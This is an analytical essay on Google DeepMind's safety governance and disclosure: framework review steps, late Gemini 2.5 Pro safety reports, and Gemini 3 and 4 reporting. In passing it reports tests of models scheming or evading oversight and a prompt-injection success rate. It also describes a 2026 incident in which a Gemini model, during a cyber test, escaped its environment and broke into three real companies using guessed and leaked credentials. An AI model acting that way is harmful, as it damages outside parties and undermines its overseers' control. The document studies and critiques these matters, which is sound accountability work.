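8. Other reviewers examine the Gemini app and other products that will use the model. Documented. Whether anyone tells them about the cyber alert is unknown.
9. GDM monitors the model after launch and sends any material change to a safety case back for review. Documented. Whether the reviewers can order a withdrawal is unknown.

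The fifth and sixth steps depend heavily on one technical judgement, whether the model has reached the CCL. Two teams could look at the same test results and disagree. If GDM concludes that the model is just below the CCL, the framework allows the launch without a safety case, but if it concludes that the model has just crossed it, GDM has to spend some of its five weeks building safeguards and persuading reviewers that they work. GDM acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which is fair, since nobody can reliably convert a score in a simulated network into expected real-world damage.

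A careful reviewer would therefore want to take part in step three, when the experts decide how close the model is, because that judgment may already be settled by the time the forum meets. The RSC or the ASC could do this earlier review well, since both are standing bodies. Version 2.0 gave them a stated part in approving the plan that followed, whereas under version 3.1 GDM may still ask them but has not promised to.

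The government might not hear about the alert either. GDM aims to share information with the authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. A model that has crossed only the alert threshold does not meet that condition, nor does a model whose safeguards GDM considers adequate.

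## The late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card or a safety report, although it had signed three sets of voluntary commitments to be open about such models. People outside the company had been using the model for at least a month before Google disclosed, in the spring of 2025, that the model's hacking ability had crossed GDM's alert threshold for cyberattacks. The alert did not bar the release because, by GDM's tests, the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself, but outsiders could not check that judgement at the time.

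### From release to full report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a GDM spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and a model card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported a week later that there was still no card. The spokesperson had also not answered Fortune's question about whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had evaluated the model.

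The first card came out on 16 April. Google then revised it at least twice before publishing a full technical report.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Document | Severe-risk results | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | None | Not mentioned |
| 28 April | 34 | Revised card | Google's own tests | Mentioned, not named |
| 9 May | 45 | Card revised again | Adds a newer version of the model | Mentioned, not named |
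| June | 84 or more | Technical report | Updated results | Findings by subject, testers not named |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was seven pages long. It listed evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) among the model's tests but left out the results, so readers could not learn from it whether the model could help build a biological weapon. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The published safety scores covered routine matters. For instance, the model broke Google's content rules in text 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said the main safety limitations were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

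Twelve days later Google published a 17-page version with details of specific evaluations, TIME reported. By 9 May, when Google revised the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) again, it covered four areas of severe risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model gave accurate and detailed technical answers but could not consistently get a user through the hardest steps. Google left open-ended questions about chemistry to outside testers and did not include their findings.
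- Cyberattacks: the March model solved 4 of 12 hard challenges on a new benchmark, each at the level of an experienced security professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months. It was testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.
- AI research: on a set of engineering tasks, the model achieved roughly 10 to 30 percent of expert human performance on average.
- Deceptive alignment: the model passed 2 of 5 tests of whether it could misbehave without an overseer noticing, and 2 of 11 tests of whether it could understand and change its own situation.

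This was effectively a fairly good safety report, though it wasn't called one. A security researcher could see what kinds of attack Google had tried and how far the model got.

Google published the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The report covered versions of the model up to 17 June and raised the score on the hard cyber challenges to 6 of 12. The figures for AI research changed much more. The model's best runs now scored between 50 and 125 percent of the best human-written solutions. The model had probably not improved that much in six weeks, because the May figure was an average and the June figure was the best of many attempts. It still had not crossed the alert threshold for AI research, which Google had set above human performance because the tasks were short and needed little background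 knowledge. That may be sensible, but Google had not explained in May that the threshold was so high.

Even the routine scores were hard to compare across documents. Between April and May, Google changed its automated tests, and the March model's advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 3.6 points to 7 in text but fell from 4.2 to 0.8 with images. Google rightly warned that the new figures were not comparable with the old ones, but outsiders could not tell which set was more accurate.

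### Three promises and no publication date

The oldest promise dates from July 2023, when Google and other AI companies signed commitments at the White House. They agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to Nolan and Kahn, the reports were to include safety evaluations, in areas such as dangerous capabilities where the company could responsibly disclose them, along with the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitments almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google itself claimed that the model beat its rivals, but they set no deadline for publishing the reports.

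In October 2023 Google also agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima meeting. Companies that follow it should "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and publish transparency reports for significant new releases. This code, too, lets companies decide when to publish.

The third set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of the summit in Seoul in May 2024. Three of its promises matter here:

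- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- They are publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- They explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

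The deadline in the Seoul commitments applies to the assessment, not to its publication. A company could finish its tests the day before launch, publish the results three months later and still argue that it had met the commitments. It could also dispute when deployment begins.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argued that Google had violated the spirit of the first promise by publishing so late, and had explicitly violated the last one by not saying whether governments had tested the model. PauseAI was about right to treat the second charge as stronger. Google had a technical defence for publishing late, though a poor one, because a promise to report on a release means little if the company can wait until it has replaced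 the model. Journalists had asked a direct question about government testing in April. The words "if at all" in the commitment meant that "no" would have been an acceptable answer, and it is hard to see how a yes or a no could have revealed a dangerous detail or a commercial secret.

### An experiment for hundreds of millions of people

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests. According to TIME's account of the interview, Google used such releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish the card at the production launch.

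This has some merit, because models change quickly during a preview and a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. Google released an updated version on 6 May, a couple of weeks earlier than planned (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). But it published an updated card three days later. It could have published a short card in March and revised it in the same way, particularly as the benchmark results in its April card were from March.

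The release was also not limited in any ordinary sense. Days before Doshi's interview, Google had opened the model to everyone who used Gemini without paying, a group that numbered in the hundreds of millions. Its stated aim was to get the model "into more people's hands asap". PauseAI dates free public access to 25 March itself. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) noted in mid-April that Google limited what people could do with the preview on its developer platforms but was making the model widely available to American college students. Usage limits reduce the number of questions each person can ask, but they do much less to prevent a dangerous answer to a single question, and Google's label for the release doesn't change that risk.

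Google's naming further weakened the distinction. In the May card, Google said the model it had previously called "Preview" was now called "Experimental (03-25)". The document Google had held back until the preview therefore described the same model that people had been using as an experiment since March.

Google had also called Bard an experiment, and according to Gennai, this meant reviewers had no say on the launch. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the label delayed the public safety document. A company that can skip a safeguard by choosing a label will be tempted to do so often, especially when a rival has just released something new.

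### Outside testers after the release

Google first mentioned outside testers in the revised card of 28 April but did not properly describe their work until June. The testers were civil society groups and companies, and Google paid them for their time. They chose their own methods and had several weeks with the model. They could switch off its safety filters, as anyone could on Google AI Studio, the company's public platform for developers.

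The outside testers' findings were mostly reassuring. One group had experts play attackers with a particular mission and judged whether the plans they made with the model's help would work. It found the model's chemistry and biology instructions too general to be much use. A group that looked at nuclear and radiological risks found the model's answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. The cyber testers considered the model capable, and much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another group tested whether the model would scheme against its users, and thought it about as able to do so as other models but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Outside testers also examined radicalisation and harms to democracy, for which Google had no equivalent tests.

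However, the outside testers had the version that Google released on 6 May. Google said that it wanted early findings and that the outsiders did not test the final model. Their work therefore came too late to give anyone outside the company a say in whether Google released the model in March, when it released an older version. It also did not cover the version that Google later declared ready for general use. The findings could still help Google improve later versions and find gaps in its internal tests.

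Google did not publicly answer the question about UK AISI until 29 August, 157 days after the release. A spokesperson told Fortune and TIME that Google's models go through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, as "part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, since Google kept developing the model until June, but the first is misleading without the second because most people would take it to mean that the institute had tested the model before launch.

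TIME also learned that Google's outside experts included Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. In its June report, Google had mentioned only an unnamed "government body" among the outsiders it brings in for models with new capabilities.

Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate, so it did not need months to vet the institute. The Seoul commitments did not require Google to give the institute access before launch, because companies have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But an institute that receives a model after its public release can only tell the government what has already happened and help with the next version.

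### The parliamentarians' letter

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was among the first to criticize the delay. When the April card appeared, he called it "meager" and saw signs of "a race to the bottom" as companies rushed to release their models. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Bankston worried that this would leave out versions Google had tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which might behave quite differently.

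PauseAI protested in June and then took the complaint to politicians. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August with the signatures of 60 parliamentarians, and now lists 63. They came from more than ten parties and included members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them were Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The letter asked Google DeepMind for three things:

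- a definition of deployment under which a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
- a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models;
- a clear statement, for each release, of which governments and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

The letter called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI's volunteers had emailed parliamentarians to ask for their support, so the 60 signatures are evidence of political concern, but not that each signatory had investigated the matter separately. The letter was also a little unfair to Google. It accurately described a "minimal" card with no substantive detail on outside evaluations, but left out the severe-risk results that Google had published in the spring. But the signatories did not yet know that UK AISI had received the model only after launch, which would have been a stronger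 criticism than most of those they made.

GDM replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It met part of the third demand by naming some testers to TIME. It did not define deployment or give a timetable for future reports, although a timetable would have been easy to provide if the March delay was only due to the time needed to write up the results.

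Other AI companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by late August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. He wanted regulation in place of company pledges. The comparison makes Google look better, but it is also the best argument for regulation, because each company could point to a competitor that had done the same or worse.

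### Gemini 2.5 Flash and Deep Think

Google's June report gave routine safety scores for both Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, but stated conclusions on the CCLs only for Pro. Google had not yet given Flash to outside testers. Its rule of thumb was to send them the most capable models with the biggest gains, which is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget if the larger model is more dangerous in every respect. On images, Flash broke Google's content rules 6.4 percentage points more often than its 1.5-generation predecessor, compared with an increase of 1.8 points for Pro. Google's staff checked the flagged answers from its models and found that nearly all were false alarms or minor.

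Google was more cautious with Deep Think, a mode in which 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. In *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post for its I/O conference in May 2025, the company said it was taking extra time to run more tests for severe risks and get advice from safety experts, and that trusted testers would get the mode first. Deep Think reached paying subscribers in August, with its own model card.

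This is one of the few times Google has publicly given safety testing as a reason to delay a Gemini release. It did not credit any review body with the decision, and Deep Think's need for a lot of computing power also favored a slow rollout. But Google's stated reason, that Deep Think was "defining the frontier", applied equally to 2.5 Pro in March, when Google called that model its most intelligent and released it to everyone.

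### When the severe-risk tests took place

Bankston offered two explanations for the gaps in the April card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Alternatively, it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until all its users had the model. The first explanation is still possible, but the second was wrong, at least as a fixed policy, because Google published its severe-risk results on 28 April, while the model was still a preview.

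Google never said that it had run the severe-risk tests before 25 March. In its statement of 2 April it named two kinds of pre-release test. Developers use development evaluations to improve a model as they train it. Staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations, which mostly concern content rules, bias and child safety, to inform the release decision. In the April card Google added its FSF evaluations to the list and wrote that "a range" of tests had taken place "prior to release", but it may have meant the release of the preview rather than of the experimental version. By 9 May it had removed the words "prior to release". An editor may have been tidying the sentence, or somebody at Google may have noticed that it wasn't accurate.

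A stronger hint comes from the May card, where Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL. Because the alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a successor reaches a CCL, Google may have released 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and tested the new model afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, then in force, called for regular tests of the most powerful models and for tests of any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. Google later wrote that it had run the full set of tests on 2.5 Pro because of its "marked improvements across the board". If the improvements were that obvious, Google had a strong reason to finish the tests before launch.

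This evidence does not prove that the tests were late, because the documents are about equally consistent with a month of careful editing and a month in which the tests were still unfinished.

The RSC should have known which was true. In the April and May cards, Google wrote that the RSC had reviewed the assurance evaluations and "made release decisions", which is more authority than GDM's website gives it. In the June report, Google wrote only that the RSC "informs release decisions". Google did not mention in any of these documents whether the RSC saw the severe-risk results before Google released the model to the public. If it did, Google could have answered most of its critics by publishing the date of each test beside its score.

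## Safety documents for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published its severe-risk findings for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025. It had released Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months earlier without any such findings. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which reached paying customers in October 2026, ran to 217 pages. Google was publishing more about its new models, and sooner, but it waited about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked, to confirm that a Gemini model had broken into three real companies.

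### Gemini 3 Pro

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and began adding it to its search engine and other services. Paying subscribers in the United States got the newest features first, according to *Google unveils Gemini's next generation* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News. Google executives believed their guardrails would stop people from using the model for purposes such as hacking.

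In February 2026 Google wrote that it had published a report with the launch of Gemini 3 Pro that explained how it tested the model against its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and why it judged the model safe to deploy. This was a change from the policy in the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Google had said that the next technical report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google still called the developer version of Gemini 3 Pro a preview, so under the old policy it could have waited months to publish the report.

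The tests followed the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), including its new level for harmful manipulation. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an excerpt from the next model's card, records that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done the same, and Google thought then that a revised version might soon reach the CCL. Either the models improved more slowly than Google expected or the CCL was further from the alert threshold than it had seemed.

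Google was also more open about outside testers. It said it had given bodies such as UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release. "Early access" suggests that the institute had Gemini 3 before the launch, but Google's account does not say how long before, or whether the institute's findings changed the model.

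### Thirteen days of restricted access

Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September 2026, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the replacement flagship model was "rolling out soon".

At first Google offered Argon to outsiders mainly through its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted organizations access to its models for cyber defense. Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Fairwind had more than 650 partners, but only some got Argon. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology platforms. Partners had to protect their logins against phishing, control which employees used the model and keep records of its use. They could not share or resell their access. Some commercial customers,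 including Deloitte, LexisNexis and Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, also tested the model early, according to CNA. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon by the time of the announcement.

Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that Tulsee Doshi told CNBC that starting this way gave Google more confidence and quickly gave defenders a model that was strong in cyber defense. Her second reason is a good one, because a model that can find software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so a hospital or a power company benefits from a head start on criminals. But Fairwind also gives vetted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, so some of the earliest outside users may have had the version that could do the most damage if it leaked.

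On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying customers. Developers and businesses could use it through the paid tier of the Gemini API, which connects other companies' software to Google's models. Subscribers to the two more expensive consumer plans could use it in the Gemini app and in Search, according to a post by Pichai quoted in Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google also released a 14-page model card and the 217-page safety report.

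The report therefore came out on the day of the wider release, possibly a little after it. The launch post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), is timestamped 16:00 UTC, and the safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is timestamped 18:00. Two hours is a minor delay compared with the three months that Gemini 2.5 Pro's users waited. The Fairwind partners, however, waited almost two weeks after the announcement for the public report, though Google may have sent them its findings privately.

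This was much better than an "experimental" release to hundreds of millions of people. Google knew who the early users were and could cut off their access, and it could still have delayed the wider launch if those users had found something alarming. But nobody outside Google could read the 217 pages and object before paying customers had the model. Google could have given outsiders that chance by publishing a draft on 30 September, when it was already advertising Argon's benchmark scores, and updating it two weeks later.

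### What Google reported about Argon

Argon was the first Gemini model for which Google's public conclusions on severe risks went clearly beyond the cyber alert. The executive summary, quoted at length in thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a significant step up in capability over earlier Gemini models. Google said it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching three thresholds:

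- the first cyber CCL;
- the first CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because of the biological information that the model could provide;
- the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, a lower threshold for models that could undermine or evade human oversight.

The very cautious wording, "cannot rule out approaching", leaves it unclear whether the release required a safety case. The framework requires an approved safety case for a model that has reached a CCL, but not for one that is approaching it. The phrase could describe a model just below the CCL or one that Google was unsure how to classify. Google said it had put mitigations in place in response to the new capabilities, which suggests that it took the possibility seriously.

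Google combined familiar safeguards, such as filtering training data and acting against users who misuse the model, with a system that monitors AI agents and responds when one does something it shouldn't. Mowshowitz wanted more detail but accepted that Google was keeping the description vague to protect trade secrets.

The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how much Google had expanded its reporting. The chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on independent external testing. A separate chapter covers whether the safeguards against misuse work, including when people try to get around them. Another covers loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop. In that chapter, Google concluded that AI was not significantly speeding up AI research from end to end,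 although some parts of the research were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

That last finding is a helpful addition for outsiders because it covers Google's internal use of its models as well as the version it sells. Gemini 2.5 Pro's documents gave scores on a set of engineering tasks, and readers had to guess from those scores what the model was doing for Google's own engineers.

There is less public evidence about who approved the release. Google said in February that the Launch Review forum approves all of GDM's model releases, so it presumably approved this one. According to Mowshowitz, the model card said that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which implies that Google had set the thresholds in advance. He did not find the phrase very comforting.

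He praised Google for publishing so much but found the safety report frustrating, mainly because it often gave scores for which "I had no way to tell what they meant". A score of 70 percent on a test of dangerous biology questions, for instance, is hard to interpret without knowing whether a graduate student would get 30 or a student with a search engine would get 90. Readers could not make much of the result unless Google published that comparison and said what score it would have found worrying. He also called the table of thresholds confusing.

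He also accused Google of "spin". Google compared Argon's scores with those of Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, and he thought it had picked whichever comparison made Argon look better. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. There can be good reasons to change the comparison, since Google may not have run a newer test on an older model, but a reader who sees only one comparison at a time can't tell whether such a reason applies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's documents had a similar problem.

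Press coverage can make the figures even harder to interpret. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* reported that Google had cut successful prompt-injection attacks, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, to "0.7% of 15 adaptive attempts". That can't be literally right, because one success in 15 attempts is almost 7 percent. Google probably meant that 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded when the attacker had up to 15 tries, which would be a good result.

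Mowshowitz also noted that AI companies increasingly rely on what they call holistic assessments, in which staff judge the overall risk from many tests together. He thought this worked in a company with a strong safety culture and failed completely in one that treated safety as a formality. He considered the practical decisions at the three leading developers reasonable so far. His judgement is useful because he reads these documents closely and has no obvious reason to flatter Google, but he can only work from what Google chooses to publish.

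### Three more models in three weeks

Argon's report was soon out of date, because Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Google again gave selected defenders access first, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). It said Carbon was the best model at finding, exploiting and patching software vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing of models and wanted to improve the guardrails before giving developers access. The Tribune's *Gemini 4 Carbon opens to developers, enterprises* reported that developers got access on 10 November, again 13 days after the announcement.

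Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model, followed on 12 November with no restricted stage. РБК-Україна's *Google дала Gemini чотири рівні мислення*, a Ukrainian report, noted the contrast with the earlier releases and said that all users of Google Search would get the model. At its highest setting, Hydrogen scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, against Argon's 50. Six weeks after reserving Argon for vetted partners, Google gave the public a model that beat it on a common measure of ability. A general index is a poor guide to whether a model can help with an attack, and Hydrogen may well be less capable of that than Argon, but readers would need Hydrogen's own severe-risk results to know.

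Google launched Gemini 4 Neon for paying customers on 18 November. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Neon replaced Argon and kept "Carbon-level protections" against severe misuse. Google had published its 217-page report on Argon 36 days earlier.

The table shows the dates for the major releases. "First access" means the first use by customers or partners outside Google, and "unconfirmed" means the date is missing, not the document.

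| Model | First access | Wider release | First model card | Full safety report | Days from first access to full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Free users by early April 2025; general availability in June | 16 April 2025 | Late June 2025 | 84 or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | General availability unconfirmed | November 2025, day unconfirmed | With the launch, by Google's account | 0, by Google's account |
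| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 or soon after, selected partners | 13 October 2026, paying customers | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Up to 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Week of 28 October 2026, selected defenders | 10 November 2026, paying customers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | Same day, including Search users | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
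| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Same day, paying customers | By about 19 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The date for Neon's card comes from El Balad's *ثورة في عالم البرمجة .. جوجل تكشف عن Gemini 4 Neon*, an Egyptian news report that cited the card's benchmark scores shortly after the launch. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) described what Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon could do and where to find them, but mentioned no safety documents. The page is a promotional roundup, so the omission is weak evidence of anything.

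The missing dates matter most for Carbon. Google told critics in 2025 that it would publish a full report once per model family. If it applies that rule to Gemini 4, Argon's report could be the only full one for the family. Carbon would then not get one, even though Google says Carbon is better at cyberattacks and could not rule out that Argon was already approaching the cyber CCL. A short update with each new model, explaining what had changed, would serve readers better than another 217-page report every three weeks.

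### Why Google published more

The timing is consistent with a response to public criticism. Google launched Gemini 3 less than three months after 60 parliamentarians complained in a letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the new documents addressed parts of that letter. Google named outside testers, gave UK AISI early access and did not use the "preview" label as a reason to delay publication. It did not adopt the letter's definition of deployment, but its handling of Gemini 3 was largely consistent with that definition.

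Competitors had been setting an example for longer. Anthropic published a system card with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. That May, Anthropic published a card of about 120 pages with Claude Opus 4. Competitors' example evidently didn't lead Google to publish on time in March, so it is unlikely to explain the change by itself. It may better explain the length of Argon's report, because business customers and commentators now compare these documents.

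The law had also changed between the two launches. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and Google said later that month that it would sign. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" by the time they put one of the most powerful models on the European market. The report must cover the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

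Argon's report has nearly the same title. The code also requires companies to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google organized the Argon report around these four risks, although its own framework uses the heading "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" for most of what the report calls loss of control. The code also generally expects independent outside evaluation. Google may have drafted one document for both audiences, or used the EU's structure because its staff already had to work with it. Either way, European rules seem to have influenced the report's form a good deal.

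The EU rules explain less well why Google DeepMind published the Gemini 3 safety report. Companies send the full EU report to regulators, and the code asks them to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to manage the risks. The European Commission also could not fine a company under these rules until August 2026, nine months after Gemini 3 came out.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does create a duty to the public. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer has had to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessment and the results, and say how far it involved outside evaluators. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for Google, though paying it would be embarrassing. The law can't have compelled the Gemini 3 report,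 because it was not yet in force. It applied to Argon, though a developer can meet this duty with a few pages in a model card.

It is also unclear whether the 13 days of restricted access counted as deployment under SB 53. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A partner that was mainly testing Argon would probably fall under the exception. One that was using Argon to repair its own software might not, and in that case the transparency report would have been due when that partner got access. Google could argue that the restricted stage was a test, and could cite Doshi's comment that it gave the company more confidence. Her other reason, getting the model to defenders as soon as possible, would not support that argument.

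In the passage quoted by thezvi, Google explained that frontier models were advancing quickly and that managing their risks responsibly required more transparency. This explanation is a little convenient, since Google had also called Gemini 2.5 Pro a big advance. But Google had more to explain by October 2026, when a model might have been approaching two CCLs.

Of these causes, the new laws are the best reason to expect the change to last, because criticism fades and competitors can become less open together, as several did in 2025. Google must now finish its assessment and some of the writing by launch day, so publishing a fuller version takes less extra work than it did in March 2025. Criticism probably did more than the laws to get Google to name outside testers in November 2025, before California required any such disclosure.

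### Three break-ins during a test

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking ability. Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, was running the test for Google and had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company. But a real company had the same name, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

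In the first incident, the model guessed a password and got into a service belonging to the real company. In two other runs, it searched the web for the company's name, found login details for other companies in public online repositories, and used them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* summarized Google's account to The Wall Street Journal.

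Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, after news that OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said nothing publicly until the Journal asked. It confirmed the story on 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

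Google said it did not consider the incidents misalignment because the model stopped each time it found that it had entered a real company's system. It also said they did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no damage. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the organization. Google said that the three companies and federal authorities had been informed, and that the model was not its latest. It did not name the model or the companies.

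Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* quotes her as saying that the events "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly". Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side within weeks.

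Some of this is persuasive. The contractor made the mistake that let the model reach the internet, the victims found out, and a model that stops is much less worrying than one that carries on. But outsiders have only Google's word for why it stopped. The bug bounty comparison is also poor, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites researchers to look for weaknesses and sets rules for them, and these three companies had invited nobody.

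Even if the incidents caused no harm, other people had reasons to want to know about them. They were evidence of what a Gemini model could do outside a benchmark, and of how safely Google's contractor, Irregular, ran its tests. Other developers also used Irregular, and its practices mattered to anyone deciding whether to trust a published cyber score. Anthropic had disclosed very similar break-ins by its Claude models in July, the same month Google learned of Gemini's, but Google chose not to follow that recent example.

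The new laws might not have required Google to tell the public either. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. A few unauthorized logins would probably not qualify, and even if they did, Google would report them to a state office rather than the public. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but those reports also go to regulators.

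This helps explain why Google did better with its safety reports than with the break-ins. When Google launches a model without a report, journalists and campaigners can complain the same day, but nobody could complain about the break-ins until the Journal found out about them. Twelve days after confirming them, Google announced Argon and said it was hardening its testing environments, among other work, before the wider release, according to Voice of Sikkim.

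## The 2026 move of the responsibility team to Google's policy arm

About a month before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was moving its roughly 90-person responsibility team from Google DeepMind (GDM) to global affairs, its lobbying and policy arm. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how chatbots affect their users. Hassabis had stopped running GDM three weeks earlier.

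### A chair without a board

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis told staff about GDM's new leadership. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over day-to-day operations to have "time and space to focus on the big picture". As chair, he would work with Pichai on AGI strategy, advise GDM's leaders and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president under Pichai, and Google named no new chief executive for GDM.

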